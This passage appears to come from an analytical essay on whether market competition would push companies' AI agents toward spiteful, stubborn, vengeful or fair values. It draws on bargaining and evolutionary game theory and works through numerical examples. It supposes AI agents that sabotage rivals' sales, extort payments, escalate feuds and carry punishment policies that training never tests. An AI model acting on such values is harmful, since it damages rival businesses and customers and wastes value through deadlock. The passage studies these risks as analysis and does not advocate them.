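The companies in these examples choose their agents deliberately, but this can produce the same goals as evolution, because a goal that no company would want to change alone is also one that a rare alternative can't profitably replace. Economists studied deliberate choice before Güth and Yaari introduced the evolutionary version.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two firms whose owners care only about profit but leave day-to-day decisions to managers. Each owner first sets the manager's pay as a mix of profit and sales revenue. The managers learn each other's contracts and then compete. When they compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner does best by rewarding sales as well as profit. A manager with that contract behaves as if the firm's costs were lower than they are and produces more, and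 the rival manager responds by producing less.

Because both owners reason this way, both lose. If each firm's profit takes the same form as in the cluster, profit per firm falls from 16 with purely profit-seeking managers to 11.52 with sales-driven ones, which is even less than the 13.5 that two spiteful agents each earn. A sales-driven manager starts from a higher level of output but still cuts half a unit for every extra unit the rival produces, whereas a spiteful agent at the stable point cuts only a third of a unit. Owners therefore gain more from making their own manager aggressive when the rival's manager is sales-driven, so they go further. Two altered goals that both make an agent more aggressive can thus lower profits by quite different amounts once everyone has adopted them.

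Although the owners lose, customers get more goods at lower prices, and the outcome is more efficient overall than it would be under ordinary competition between the two firms. The cluster has no customers who could benefit, so nothing offsets the waste.

When the managers compete by setting prices for somewhat different products, the direction reverses. Each owner now wants a manager who will keep prices high, because the rival will then raise its own. Owners therefore penalize managers for additional sales, and both firms earn more than they would with managers who simply maximized profit. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation moves quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion. By the same logic, if online shops handed their pricing to agents whose programming rivals could see, the agents would be gentler towards one another and customers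 would pay more.

Fershtman and Judd did not let owners reward a manager according to the other firm's profit, partly because paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal collusion. But they noted that an owner could get a similar effect without a special contract by hiring someone known to prefer aggressive advertising. A company that picks an AI agent with a known temperament would be doing the same thing. Heifetz and colleagues extended the point, showing that in almost every game a player can gain by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from its own.

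Fershtman and Judd also found that as the number of firms grows, the best contract approaches a plain instruction to maximize profit, which is what a monopolist with no rival to influence would use. Uncertainty about costs weakens the distortion too, especially when the two firms' costs move independently, because an owner who doesn't know what conditions the manager will face is more likely to distort the goal by the wrong amount. These results suggest that the pressure on AI agents would be strongest where a few of them face each other in conditions their principals understand well.

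Both owners lose from this contest, but they could avoid it if conditions were perfectly predictable, because each could order its manager to produce a fixed amount. Fershtman and Judd showed that ordinary competition would then also be a stable outcome, and they thought owners would probably settle on it because both prefer it. When conditions vary, however, owners want managers who can adapt, and companies want AI agents for much the same reason. A manager who can adapt to changing conditions can also adapt to a rival's aggression.

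### How a fixed sum differs

Spite works differently when two agents divide a fixed sum, as in the earlier case of 100 units and a final offer. A responder with a visible α of −1/3 refuses anything under 25, so the proposer has to offer 25 instead of the 1 that a selfish responder would accept. The spiteful agent again does better than a selfish one, but its gain comes entirely from the proposer, and the total they receive is still 100 units.

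Two spiteful agents can still reach a deal, because each will accept as little as a quarter of the total. Even an agent with α = −1 will accept half. As long as each agent can see the other's values, spite up to that level moves units from one side to the other without destroying any, and the companies avoid the joint loss they suffered in the cluster. Intransigent agents have no such limit on what they demand.

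## Stubborn demands and the cost of deadlock

How much a stubborn agent gets depends on its rival. In the $100 split that Miller and colleagues describe, an agent that insists on $80 will probably get it from a flexible rival, but two agents that both insist on $80 get nothing. Miller and colleagues don't know what kinds of negotiation an AGI will expect to face, so they think it is very uncertain how the AGI would change its values to bargain better.

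Their example involves a single meeting, but the first and third premises of the drift argument concern what happens over many meetings. They address whether stubbornness is still advantageous after others have copied it, and whether the losses from deadlock limit it.

### A population of stubborn and flexible agents

Suppose many companies send agents to split $100. The agents meet at random, and each can see whether the other is stubborn. Two flexible agents take $50 each. A stubborn agent takes $80 from a flexible one and leaves it $20. Two stubborn agents deadlock and get nothing. Over time, companies switch to whichever kind of agent earns more.

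If p is the share of agents that are stubborn, their average earnings are

stubborn: 80(1 − p)
flexible: 20p + 50(1 − p).

The first stubborn agent earns almost $80 per meeting while everyone else earns about $50, so other companies copy it. When half the agents are stubborn, they average $40 and the flexible ones $35. The two kinds earn the same when 60% are stubborn. At 70%, the stubborn agents average $24 and the flexible ones $29, and companies start to switch back.

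At that point 36% of meetings end in deadlock and everyone averages $32, compared with $50 before the first company made its agent stubborn. No company gains by going back to a flexible agent, since that would earn $32 too. The losses from deadlock stop stubborn agents from spreading further, but only once they earn no more than flexible ones.

The example so far assumes that the two sides lose only the deal when they deadlock. If failed talks also led to a lawsuit that cost each side $60, the stubborn share would settle at about 27% and average earnings at about $42. In general, if deadlock costs each side c dollars on top of the lost deal, the stubborn share is 30/(50 + c).

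| Result of deadlock for each side | Stubborn agents | Meetings ending in deadlock | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets $10 | 75% | 56% | $27.50 |
| Gets nothing | 60% | 36% | $32 |
| Loses $60 | 27% | 7% | $42 |
| Loses $250 | 10% | 1% | $47 |

A higher c makes stubborn agents rarer, but their share never reaches zero because they hardly ever meet each other when they are rare. Companies also earn more on average when deadlock is more expensive, because it happens much less often. If deadlock were cheap enough to leave each side with $20, a flexible agent would gain nothing by giving in to a demand for $80, and stubborn agents would take over completely.

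Biologists know this pattern from the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious fighting. Hawks fight over a resource until they win or are injured, and doves retreat from hawks. If the harm from an injury is greater than the value of the resource, the stable share of hawks is the value divided by the harm. Otherwise, everyone becomes a hawk. The main difference in the bargaining version is that a dove that gives way gets $20 rather than nothing.

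The 60% figure applies to a large population. If two companies deal only with each other, the stable outcome is one stubborn agent and one flexible agent. The company with the stubborn agent would get $50 instead of $80 if it switched to a flexible one, and the other company would get nothing instead of $20 if it switched to a stubborn one. Each company therefore wants to be the first to commit, as in the patent case.

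### How much to demand

In the population that is 60% stubborn, an agent that demanded $90 instead of $80 would do better than the rest. Like the other stubborn agents, it would get nothing when it met another stubborn agent, but it would take $90 from each flexible one and average $36 per meeting, compared with $32 for everyone else. If agents like this replaced the ones that demand $80, the stubborn share would rise to 80% and average earnings would fall to $18. With demands of $99, 98% of agents would be stubborn and average earnings would be about $2. An agent gains by demanding more than the others because stubborn agents make money only from flexible ones, and whoever demands the most gets the most from them.

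This strongest form of the drift argument assumes that every agent is either greedy or willing to give in. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) also allows agents to insist on half. Its "obstinate" agents make the same demand of everyone, while its "sophisticated" agents recognize what kind of opponent they face and adapt. When the size of the sum is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split.

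To see why, suppose that some agents insist on $50 and the rest are flexible, so that everyone earns $50. An agent that demands the full $100 gets it from a flexible agent, which loses nothing by agreeing, and gets nothing from a firm one. It earns more than $50 on average only if more than half of the agents are flexible. For a demand of $80, the flexible share must exceed 62.5%. So if a majority insists on half, every greedier demand earns less than $50 on average and can't spread. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) gives this majority as the condition for stability in Ellingsen's model, where stability means that no rare alternative can do better, though some do equally well. No other mix of agents is stable in this sense.

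An agent that insists on half is stubborn, since it would rather get nothing than accept $49. But two such agents never deadlock with each other, so every agent can become this stubborn without anyone losing money. Ellingsen's result supports the first premise only for demands of up to half.

The outcome depends on which kind of agent becomes common first. In the population where 60% of agents demand $80, a newcomer that insisted on $50 would get it only from the flexible 40%, so it would average $20, less than the $32 that everyone else earns. Agents that insist on half can keep greedy agents from spreading, but they can't easily take hold where greedy agents are already common. Dawid and Dermietzel report a similar finding from simulations by Carpenter (2002), in which the population converged on equal splits only if at least a certain share of agents insisted on half.

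Even an established norm of equal splits can break down. As long as everyone splits equally, firm and flexible agents earn the same, so flexible agents can replace firm ones by chance. If the firm agents lose their majority, greedy demands become profitable again because flexible agents accommodate them. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents that bargained for 50,000 periods, copied successful agents, and occasionally switched to a random strategy. When every agent had a fixed demand, almost all of them soon demanded half. When the simulation also included agents that adapt to their opponents, the population went through repeated spells of disagreement and unequal demands.

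Ellingsen's result also assumes that both sides know what they are dividing. In the patent case, the first company's agent might insist on half of the extra $10 million, giving its company $7 million in total. The second company's agent might insist on half of the whole $13 million, or $6.5 million. These demands add up to $13.5 million, more than is available, so the agents deadlock even though each wants only half of what it thinks they are dividing. Ellingsen finds that when conditions are noisy enough, adaptable agents can again survive in the population. Greedy agents can then exploit them, and some talks fail.

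Miller and colleagues find a related problem with blackmail. An agent could protect itself by coming to hate giving in, but it would need to know what counts as giving in. They regard an opponent who won't settle for less than $80 as close to a blackmailer, and ask how that opponent differs from someone who reasonably asks for $50, or from a barista who won't sell a latte for less than $3.95.

### Toughness in small amounts

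An agent can also be slightly tougher than is best for its principal. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004), bargainers differ in how tough they are, and each adjusts to the toughness it sees in the other. The paper identifies a class of bargaining procedures under which the population ends up moderately tough.

*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) works through an example of a buyer and a seller. In dollar terms, the item is worth anything from $0 to $100 to each of them, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. Both submit a sealed price, and they trade if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Because each side shades its price to get a better deal, they trade only when the item is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller, which happens in 28% of meetings.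 Each side gains $7.03 per meeting on average, counting failed talks as zero.

A tough seller bargains as if the item were worth more to it than it is, and a tough buyer as if it were worth less. If only the seller shifts its value this way, by $10, its average gain rises to $7.40 and the buyer's falls to $5.13. If the buyer responds with a $10 shift, each gains $5.40 on average. Neither can then do better by changing on its own, so both stay tough and earn less than they did at the start. They now trade only when the item is worth at least $40 more to the buyer than to the seller, which happens in 18% of meetings.

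Toughness stops increasing at $10 because each further dollar improves the price in completed deals but prevents some deals from going through. The balance between these effects depends on the bargaining procedure. For toughness to be stable on both sides, each side's average gain from a completed deal, before anyone becomes tough, must be less than a third of the range of values. Here the gain is $25 and the range is $100, so the condition is met. If a procedure let through only very profitable deals, the loss from missing one would outweigh the better prices that toughness brings.

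Raising the cost of deadlock has a less straightforward effect in this model than in the $100 game. Heifetz, Segev and Talley consider paying both sides whenever they reach a deal, which gives them the same incentive as a fine for failing to reach one. A payment of about $33 to each side raises the stable level of toughness from $10 to about $17, because each deal is worth more. But it also makes more deals possible, and the share of meetings that end in one rises from 18% to 50%. Agents can therefore become tougher while deadlock becomes rarer, so a fall in failed talks doesn't by itself mean that agents' values have softened.

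### Pretending to be stubborn

In these models each agent can see how stubborn or tough the other is, but economists have also studied bargainers who can only suspect that they face someone stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) describes a model by Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul in which there is a slight chance that a player is committed to holding out for a certain share. The result resembles a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give up. A flexible player then has a reason to act like a committed one. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment on the model, in which participants imitated the stubborn types that the experimenters had introduced.

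If flexible agents can pretend to be stubborn, it is less obvious why truly stubborn ones would survive. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, assume that rational players' more sophisticated behaviour reduces their payoff. However small that reduction is, a population of only rational players isn't stable, and a stable one must include some players with fixed patterns of behaviour. This may be because, if rational players all settled on the same demand, a simpler player that always made that demand would get the same deals without the reduction. The same might apply to AI agents, since following a fixed rule takes less computing than reasoning about a rival.

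This result makes it likely that some stubborn agents will persist, but it does not establish how much damage they will do. In the working-paper version, Abreu and Sethi report that stability is compatible with anything from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus. Players with fixed behaviour are most common when losses are either negligible or almost total.

Whether tough bargaining survives selection also depends on the bargaining procedure. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that it survives in a two-stage version of the demand game, where it may waste almost all of the surplus. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates tough behaviour unless the proposer can directly observe that the responder has committed to rejecting low offers.

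### Fairness as a rival outcome

Agents that care about fairness can also do well in bargaining. In Torsell's 2026 preprint *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, agents that dislike inequality in either direction displace selfish ones. Two agents repeatedly divide 10 units, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If their demands total more than 10, both get nothing. The fair-minded agents lose a quarter of a unit of utility for every unit of difference between the shares (e and g are both 0.25 in the earlier notation).

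Each agent plays 50 rounds with the same partner and doesn't need to know what the partner values. It starts with random expectations, keeps track of the partner's demands, and chooses whatever does best against them. A pair that split equally from the start would earn 250 units each. Torsell's simulations gave these averages:

| | With a selfish partner | With a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
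| Selfish agent earns | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded agent earns | 236 | 234 |

A fair-minded agent earns more than a selfish one with either kind of partner. So if higher-earning agents become more common, fair-minded agents replace selfish ones even if they start out rare. In a separate test with populations of 200, fair-minded agents took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. The advantage persisted when Torsell changed the strength of the aversion and most of the possible demands, but it nearly vanished when the possible demands were 4, 5 and 6.

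Fair-minded agents do well partly because they are harder to push below half. Suppose an agent expects its partner to demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent gives in and demands 2.5 once it thinks 7.5 is more likely than not. A fair-minded agent gives in only if it puts the chance above about 71%. So when a mixed pair settles on an unequal split, the fair-minded agent usually gets 7.5. This happened in about 7% of Torsell's runs, while the selfish agent came out ahead in about 2%. Pairs of fair-minded agents also waste less because they agree after about 3 rounds on average, compared with 6 for selfish pairs.

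Fair-mindedness, the trait that spreads here, includes a mild form of stubbornness. A fair-minded agent that is behind ranks offers as a spiteful agent with α = −0.2 would. But it also dislikes being ahead, so it is slower than a selfish agent to demand 7.5. Like Ellingsen's agents that insist on half, it resists a bad deal without pressing for one that favours itself.

The two models have different competitors, so this result doesn't contradict the case where 60% of agents demand $80. Torsell's model has no agent that insists on a large share, and Torsell warns that little can be inferred from the result about populations with other preferences. Such an agent would also struggle because of how agents learn. If it always demanded 7.5 from partners with average starting expectations, a selfish partner learning at Torsell's speed would keep demanding 5 for about 25 rounds before giving in,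 and a fair-minded one wouldn't give in within 50. In that time, the stubborn agent would collect about 180 units from the first and nothing from the second.

If partners learned ten times as fast, the stubborn agent would collect more than 300 from either of them, well above what fair-minded agents earn. If they could see from the start that it would never back down, it would get its 7.5 in every round. Fairness wins in Torsell's model because no agent is committed to demanding a large share, and slow learning would protect fairness if one were. Companies that let rivals inspect their agents would remove the protection that slow learning provides.

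Fair-minded agents also need the power to refuse if they are to get better offers. *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2005) compares the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. In the ultimatum game, a visible dislike of inequality brings better offers, just as visible spite does. Under the paper's formula, an agent with an inequality aversion of 0.5 must be offered about 31 out of 100 before it will accept, and an agent with an aversion of 1 must be offered about 41.

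In the dictator game, the same dislike of inequality only leads an agent to give money away. When a strongly inequality-averse agent meets a selfish one and chance decides which of them divides the 100, the averse agent averages 25 and the selfish one 75. Selection therefore favours inequality aversion in the first game but removes any noticeable amount of it in the dictator game.

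## Vengefulness as deterrence, and how it misfires

In the ultimatum game, the worst thing an agent can do to its rival is refuse an offer. Many agents will be able to do more damage. Suppose two online sellers each have an AI agent on the same marketplace, and either agent can divert orders from the other. An attack gains the attacker $10,000 and costs the victim $10,000. The victim can retaliate by undercutting the attacker's best-selling product for a week, which costs the victim $4,000 and the attacker $15,000.

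Undercutting the attacker costs the victim 4 and the attacker 15, and it doesn't bring back the lost orders. A selfish victim would only increase its loss from 10 to 14, so it never retaliates, and a rival that knows this attacks whenever it can. A vengeful victim also values harm to those who have wronged it. If it values each unit of harm at v, retaliation is worth 15v − 4 to it, so it retaliates whenever v is above 4/15, or about 0.27. The attacker would then gain 10 and lose 15, for a net loss of 5. An attacker that can see what the victim values therefore leaves the orders alone, and the victim never has to spend the 4.

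When vengefulness works as a deterrent, it leads to smaller losses than the other hawkish values. The spiteful agent in the computing cluster overbooks in every meeting, and two agents that both demand $80 deadlock every time they meet. But two vengeful agents that never make mistakes do not harm each other and lose nothing, however vengeful they are. The losses that stopped stubborn agents from spreading beyond 60% of the population would therefore not stop vengeful agents like these.

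### Anger as a commitment

Omohundro's suggestion that an AI might add to its goals a taste for revenge, even at a loss to itself, resembles theories of human emotion. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in a 1988 book, proposed that strong feelings make people's threats and promises believable. In Frank's version, as Collins (2012) summarizes it in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger can make them punish a cheat when it would be in their interest to let the matter go.

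Pinker (1997), in *How the Mind Works*, compares passions such as vengefulness to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which automatically destroys all life on Earth if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviets haven't yet announced it. Anger, too, deters only if others know about it, and Pinker thinks this is why vengeful people care about honour and avenge even minor insults in public. He notes that codes of honour are strongest where people can't rely on the law, as among herders and street gangs.

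An emotion that ignores costs can drive people to fight when they have little left to protect. Pinker repeats Frank's example of Britain, which retook the Falkland Islands from Argentina in 1982, when it no longer had an empire to defend. Frank points out that Britain could have given each islander a Scottish castle and a lifetime pension for the same money.

### Revenge and trust

In the marketplace, deterrence only prevents a transfer of 10. *Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) examines a game in which deterrence makes both players better off. One player decides whether to trust a partner, and both get nothing if she doesn't. If she does, the partner can either cooperate, which gives each player 1, or cheat, which gives the partner 2 and the first player −1. Nobody would trust the partner if cheating went unpunished. In the paper's numerical example, a vengeful player who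 is cheated gives up 2 to reduce the cheat's payoff by 4, so a partner who expects this cooperates.

Friedman and Singh then add two kinds of error. In their example, players do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time, and partners misjudge whether a player is vengeful 10% of the time. When vengeful players are a small minority, partners may cooperate only with those who look vengeful. The vengeful then have an average payoff of 0.418, and the selfish −0.036. When more than 75% of players are vengeful, partners cooperate with everyone, and the selfish average 0.855 while the vengeful average 0.760. Both types of player now benefit from the fear of revenge, but only the vengeful lower their own payoffs by punishing partners who cheat by mistake.

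In the long run, the model allows two outcomes. In one, vengeful and selfish players coexist, get the same payoff and gain from trust. In the other, nobody is vengeful and nobody trusts anyone. The first outcome requires unintended actions to be fairly rare. Friedman and Singh report a maximum rate of about 23% in one case and 13% in another, depending on how easily partners can recognize vengefulness. In the numerical example, a vengeful player gains 1 from a partner who cooperates but loses 3 to one who cheats, including what it gives up to take revenge, so it benefits from trusting only if fewer than a quarter of partners cheat.

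Moving from the second outcome to the first is difficult because a little vengefulness doesn't deter attacks. In the marketplace, a victim with v = 0.2 would never retaliate, so rivals would attack it as before. Spite, by contrast, raised an agent's earnings in the cluster even at −0.1. Friedman and Singh suggest that mild vengefulness may first have become useful in small groups. A company that edits its agent can skip this stage by choosing a value above the threshold at once.

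Reciprocity can also prevent conflict in bargaining. Poulsen (2001), in *Reciprocity, Materialism and Welfare*, finds that reciprocal preferences can survive if players know enough about what their opponents want. But the evolution of preferences may leave players materially better or worse off than if they had all stayed selfish, depending on the population's starting point.

### False alarms and feuds

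An agent whose orders suddenly fall can't always tell whether a rival diverted them or customers lost interest. Let q be the chance that it retaliates against a rival that did nothing, and m the chance that it misses a real attack. A rival that doesn't attack loses 15q on average, while one that attacks gains 10 and loses an average of 15(1 − m) to retaliation. Not attacking is better for the rival only if m + q is less than 1/3. Above that, rivals attack the vengeful agent as often as a selfish one, and the vengeful agent also loses something each time it retaliates.

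A harsher punishment would deter attacks even at higher error rates. If retaliation reduced the attacker's payoff by 30 and the victim's by 8, it would deter attacks as long as the error rates added up to less than 2/3. Companies with unreliable information therefore have a reason to make their agents harsher, although each false alarm would then destroy 38 instead of 19.

As long as deterrence holds, a vengeful agent with selfish rivals can make many mistakes and still lose less than a selfish victim does. Even if it raised a false alarm in a quarter of its meetings, it would lose an average of only 1 per meeting, compared with the selfish victim's 10.

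This changes if the rival is vengeful too and treats retaliation as a fresh wrong. It did nothing to provoke the price cut, so it undercuts the first agent in return, and the first agent strikes back again. Each round costs whoever retaliates 4 and the other 15. After two rounds, each company has lost 19, though neither agent ever diverted an order. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* recalls that Frank's book opens with a similar feud, in which Hatfields massacred McCoys and the killers then suffered revenge.

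To see when vengefulness is still an advantage, suppose each agent can attack the other once per meeting and always notices when it is attacked. Two selfish agents attack each other and come out even. A vengeful agent can attack a selfish one without being attacked back, so the first vengeful agent in a selfish population earns almost 10 per meeting, and other companies copy it. Once rivals are vengeful, a selfish agent loses 10 to their attacks and another 15q to their false alarms. Two vengeful agents don't attack each other, but either may start a feud by mistake. If feuds last L rounds on average, each agent loses about 19qL per meeting.

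A company with vengeful rivals therefore does better with a vengeful agent of its own if

q < 10/(19L − 15).

For feuds that last 5 rounds on average, the limit is a false-alarm rate of 12.5%. It falls to 5.7% for 10 rounds and about 1.1% for 50. Below the limit, companies can be stuck with vengeful agents. With 10-round feuds and a false-alarm rate of 5%, each company loses 9.5 per meeting, whereas both would have broken even with selfish agents. But if only one company went back to a selfish agent, it would lose 10.75.

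An agent that looks ahead may decide not to start a feud. If it expects one blow in return, its company stands to lose 19 rather than 4 from retaliating, so it will retaliate only if its vengefulness v is above 19/15, or about 1.27. A less vengeful agent would not retaliate, but a rival known to hit back could then attack it safely. Two agents with v = 1.5 would keep fighting even if they foresaw every blow, because each gains 3.5 by its own values from an exchange of blows in which its company loses 19.

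### Punishments that training never tests

If a threat always works, nobody finds out whether it is excessive. Macé and colleagues give a toy example from machine learning, in which agents trained together learn to cooperate because each would punish the other forever for a single betrayal, a policy game theorists call a grim trigger. Since the agents never betray each other during training, they never carry out the punishment, and training does nothing to make it milder.

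The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* illustrates the general point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to blame the other or stay silent. If the first suspect always blames the second, one best response for the second is to always blame the first. Another is to blame the first until the first has stayed silent ten times, and then stay silent forever. Staying silent forever would be foolish, but including it in the plan does no harm because the first suspect never stays silent.

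Vengeful values carry a particular risk of excess. In the marketplace, the victim loses 4/15 for each unit of harm, and a vengeful agent values that unit at more than 4/15. If the agent could do more harm at the same rate, it would want to do as much as possible. Friedman and Singh avoid this in their model by making each further unit of harm less satisfying than the last.

If training includes no attacks and no false alarms, an agent that would spend 400 to do 1,500 of damage earns exactly as much as the original agent. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and selfish rivals, the original agent loses an average of 0.04 per meeting and the more vengeful one loses 4, so training would favour the original. Mistakes are useful here because they make agents carry out their threats and lose by doing so. They have the same effect in Friedman and Singh's model, where partners sometimes cheat and a more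 vengeful player spends more on each punishment. Greater vengefulness is also easier to recognize, and the level that survives balances this against the extra spending.

Training that never tests a punishment leaves both excessive and mild punishments uncorrected, so something else must make them excessive. Macé and colleagues suggest that a desire to punish may be simpler to learn than how to work out which punishments are useful. AI systems might also acquire the desire by imitating people. According to a review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which Macé and colleagues quote, people who set a punishment pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will prevent another. Jackson and colleagues add that people often cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but may arrive at this explanation afterwards.

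### From deterrence to extortion

Whether a vengeful agent protects its company or robs others depends on what it counts as a wrong. Suppose the first seller's agent demands a payment of 12 from its rival and treats a refusal as a wrong. The rival loses 12 if it pays and 15 if it refuses, so it pays. The agent threatens the same punishment as before and its desire for revenge is no stronger, so anyone who inspected only the strength of that desire would see no difference.

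Anger can support excessive demands in people too. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) describes an online ultimatum game in which people divided a dollar after receiving a message and a short video from the responder, who was really an actress. When she demanded at least 70%, people offered her more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. When she demanded 50%, her expression made no difference. Reed and DeScioli conclude that anger made the larger demand more credible, while the smaller one was believable without it.

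Vengefulness can also protect an agent from extortion. Miller and colleagues remark that a blackmailer would prefer a victim with little desire for revenge that would also hurt the victim. A visible hatred of giving in protects a victim too, unless both sides commit themselves before either sees what the other has done. In that case, the victim refuses and the blackmailer punishes it, so the victim loses 15 and the blackmailer loses 4.

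Pinker describes an escalation of this kind. Protesters lie down on a railway line to block a train, so the company tells the driver to set the train moving slowly, jump out and walk beside it. The protesters have to scramble away. Next time they handcuff themselves to the track. This works only if the driver sees them in time, so the company assigns a near-sighted driver.

An agent that wants to refuse blackmail but still do ordinary business has to tell the two apart. Miller and colleagues found it hard to distinguish a demand for $80 from a barista's price for a latte, and they add that the agent should still be willing to bribe some of its enemies to become allies. One possible test is whether the other side would want to carry out its threat after a refusal. A barista would rather keep the coffee than give it away, but a selfish extortionist wouldn't spend 4 to hurt someone who hadn't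 paid. A vengeful extortionist would, so the test would mistake its threat for ordinary business.

Another test is what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. The barista would still have kept the coffee, but the extortionist would have left its rival alone. This test doesn't separate extortion from deterrence, though, because an agent that threatens to punish attacks is also threatening harm it would not otherwise do. They differ because an attacker has no right to the orders it diverts, and an extortionist has no right to the payment it demands.

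Agents may disagree about such rights. A drug company that thinks another's product infringes its patent will see an unpaid royalty as theft, while the other company sees the demand for payment as extortion. Two vengeful agents that took their companies' sides could start a feud even if neither was mistaken about what the other had done.

### How much retaliation cooperation needs

An agent that never retaliated would be easy to exploit. Bowles and Gintis (2003), in *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, suggest that many people are predisposed to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when the punisher ends up worse off. They say that such punishment sustains high levels of cooperation in experiments and in natural settings.

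Guala, in *Reciprocity*, contrasts this view with one that emphasizes the benefits of long-term cooperation and ways of deterring free-riders that require little sacrifice. Macé and colleagues note a dispute over whether laboratory findings on third-party punishment hold in ordinary life. If deterrence that requires little sacrifice is usually enough, AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly have less need for vengeful values. Even a selfish agent has reason to punish an attack if it expects many more, just as it had reason to refuse the first of ten low offers. A desire for revenge adds most to deterrence when the parties won't meet again.

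Even then, revenge may not be enough. Dufwenberg, Smith and Van Essen (2009), in *Hold-up*, study people who invest too little in a joint project because contracts don't fully protect them from their partners. In their analysis, the threat of revenge can reduce this problem only when the investor controls the proceeds, and their experiment supported this prediction.

Developers might be able to get deterrence without giving agents a desire for revenge. Macé and colleagues say developers could in principle train "updateless" punishment policies, under which an agent carries out the punishments it would have been wise to commit to beforehand. In the marketplace, if such an agent could detect attacks reliably, it would need to impose a loss of only slightly more than 10 on an attacker, and would have no desire to inflict more. Macé and colleagues expect such policies to be hard to train in practice,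 especially where developers have little control over what their systems come to value.

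## When rivals cannot see the values, ignore them, or choose other partners

The vengeful seller's agent was safe from attack only because its rivals knew it would hit back. Nearly all the gains described so far depend on a rival that sees what the agent values and gives way, so the first premise of the drift argument does too. But rivals may be unable to see an agent's values, or they may see them and either carry on as before or find someone else to deal with.

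### Spite that nobody sees

In the shared computing cluster, two selfish agents book 4 units each and each company earns 16. Suppose the first company gives its agent a spite weight of −1/3 and the rival doesn't find out. The rival keeps booking 4 units, and the spiteful agent books about 4.67. The rival's earnings fall to 13.33, but the first company's also fall, to 15.56. When the rival could see the spite, the first company earned 17.28.

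If a rival finds out about the agent's spite in only some meetings, and the agent can tell which ones, a weight of −1/3 raises earnings as long as the rival finds out more than about 26% of the time. For a weight of −0.1 the threshold is about 8%, because mild spite loses very little when it goes unseen. Poor visibility therefore reduces the profitable amount of spite without eliminating it. If the rival finds out in one meeting out of ten, the best weight against a selfish rival is about −0.065, which adds less than 0.02 to the company's average earnings of 16.

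The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied how preferences evolve when agents can have any preferences over the outcomes of a game in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Wang and Wu (2026) summarize the results in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. Self-interested behaviour is robust if nobody can see anyone else's preferences, but if everyone can, only efficient outcomes (those with the highest material payoffs) survive. Both results also hold when visibility is close to one of these extremes.

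The first result describes how agents behave, and their motives may differ. Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, note that when preferences are hidden, selection may lead agents only to act as if they were selfish. A hidden hatred of unequal deals does not lower an agent's payoff if nobody offers it one, so the hatred could survive unnoticed until somebody does.

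The effect of a signal about an opponent's preferences depends on how much it reveals as well as how often it arrives. Dekel and colleagues found that a fully revealing signal can upset otherwise stable behaviour even if it arrives very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each side would lose by changing its action alone, remains stable however often the signal arrives. Two selfish agents that book 4 units each are in such an equilibrium. A rare leak of a rival agent's complete instructions might therefore change behaviour more than frequent vague hints about its temperament.

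### The secret handshake

Dekel and colleagues find that only efficient outcomes survive full visibility. In Possajennikov's model, however, agents with a weight of −1/3 are stable in the cluster even though their companies earn 13.5 each and could earn 18. The results differ because Possajennikov considers only newcomers that maximize their own payoff plus some multiple of their rival's, whereas Dekel and colleagues also allow newcomers with other kinds of preferences.

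Suppose a few new agents are indifferent between all outcomes, so they are willing to book any amount. When one meets a spiteful agent, it books 4.5 units and earns 13.5, just as another spiteful agent would. When two new agents meet, they recognize each other, and each book 3 units and earn 18. If the new agents make up 1% of the population, they average 13.545 and everyone else averages 13.5, so their share grows. The economist Arthur Robson described this kind of invasion, known as the secret handshake, in 1990.

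Agents like these could also displace selfish agents, which earn only 16. They could invade the population that splits $100, where 60% of agents insist on $80 and everyone averages $32. A newcomer that demands $80 from the existing agents but splits equally with its own kind earns $32 on average against the existing agents and $50 with its own kind. The first premise requires agents to see one another's values, but this also helps cooperative agents find each other.

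The existing agents can also see the newcomers, however. In Dekel and colleagues' model they have no reason to act on this, because they care only about outcomes and not about whom they face. Herold and Kuzmics let agents care about whom they face. In the cluster, an existing spiteful agent could then book 4.5 units with its own kind and 12 with anyone else. Booking 12 makes each unit worth nothing, or less than nothing if the newcomer books any, so newcomers can't earn anything from the existing agents. If newcomers were 1% of the population, they would earn 0.18 on average and the existing agents about 13.4.

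Herold and Kuzmics show that, with preferences of this kind, almost any outcome can be stable if all players get the same payoff and that payoff is higher than the lowest an opponent could force on them. Hostility to strangers, which Macé and colleagues would call group-specific spite, could protect a wasteful population from reform or a cooperative one from hawks. Once values are fully visible and agents can treat different kinds of opponent differently, the theory no longer predicts which way a population will drift.

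### Deception about values

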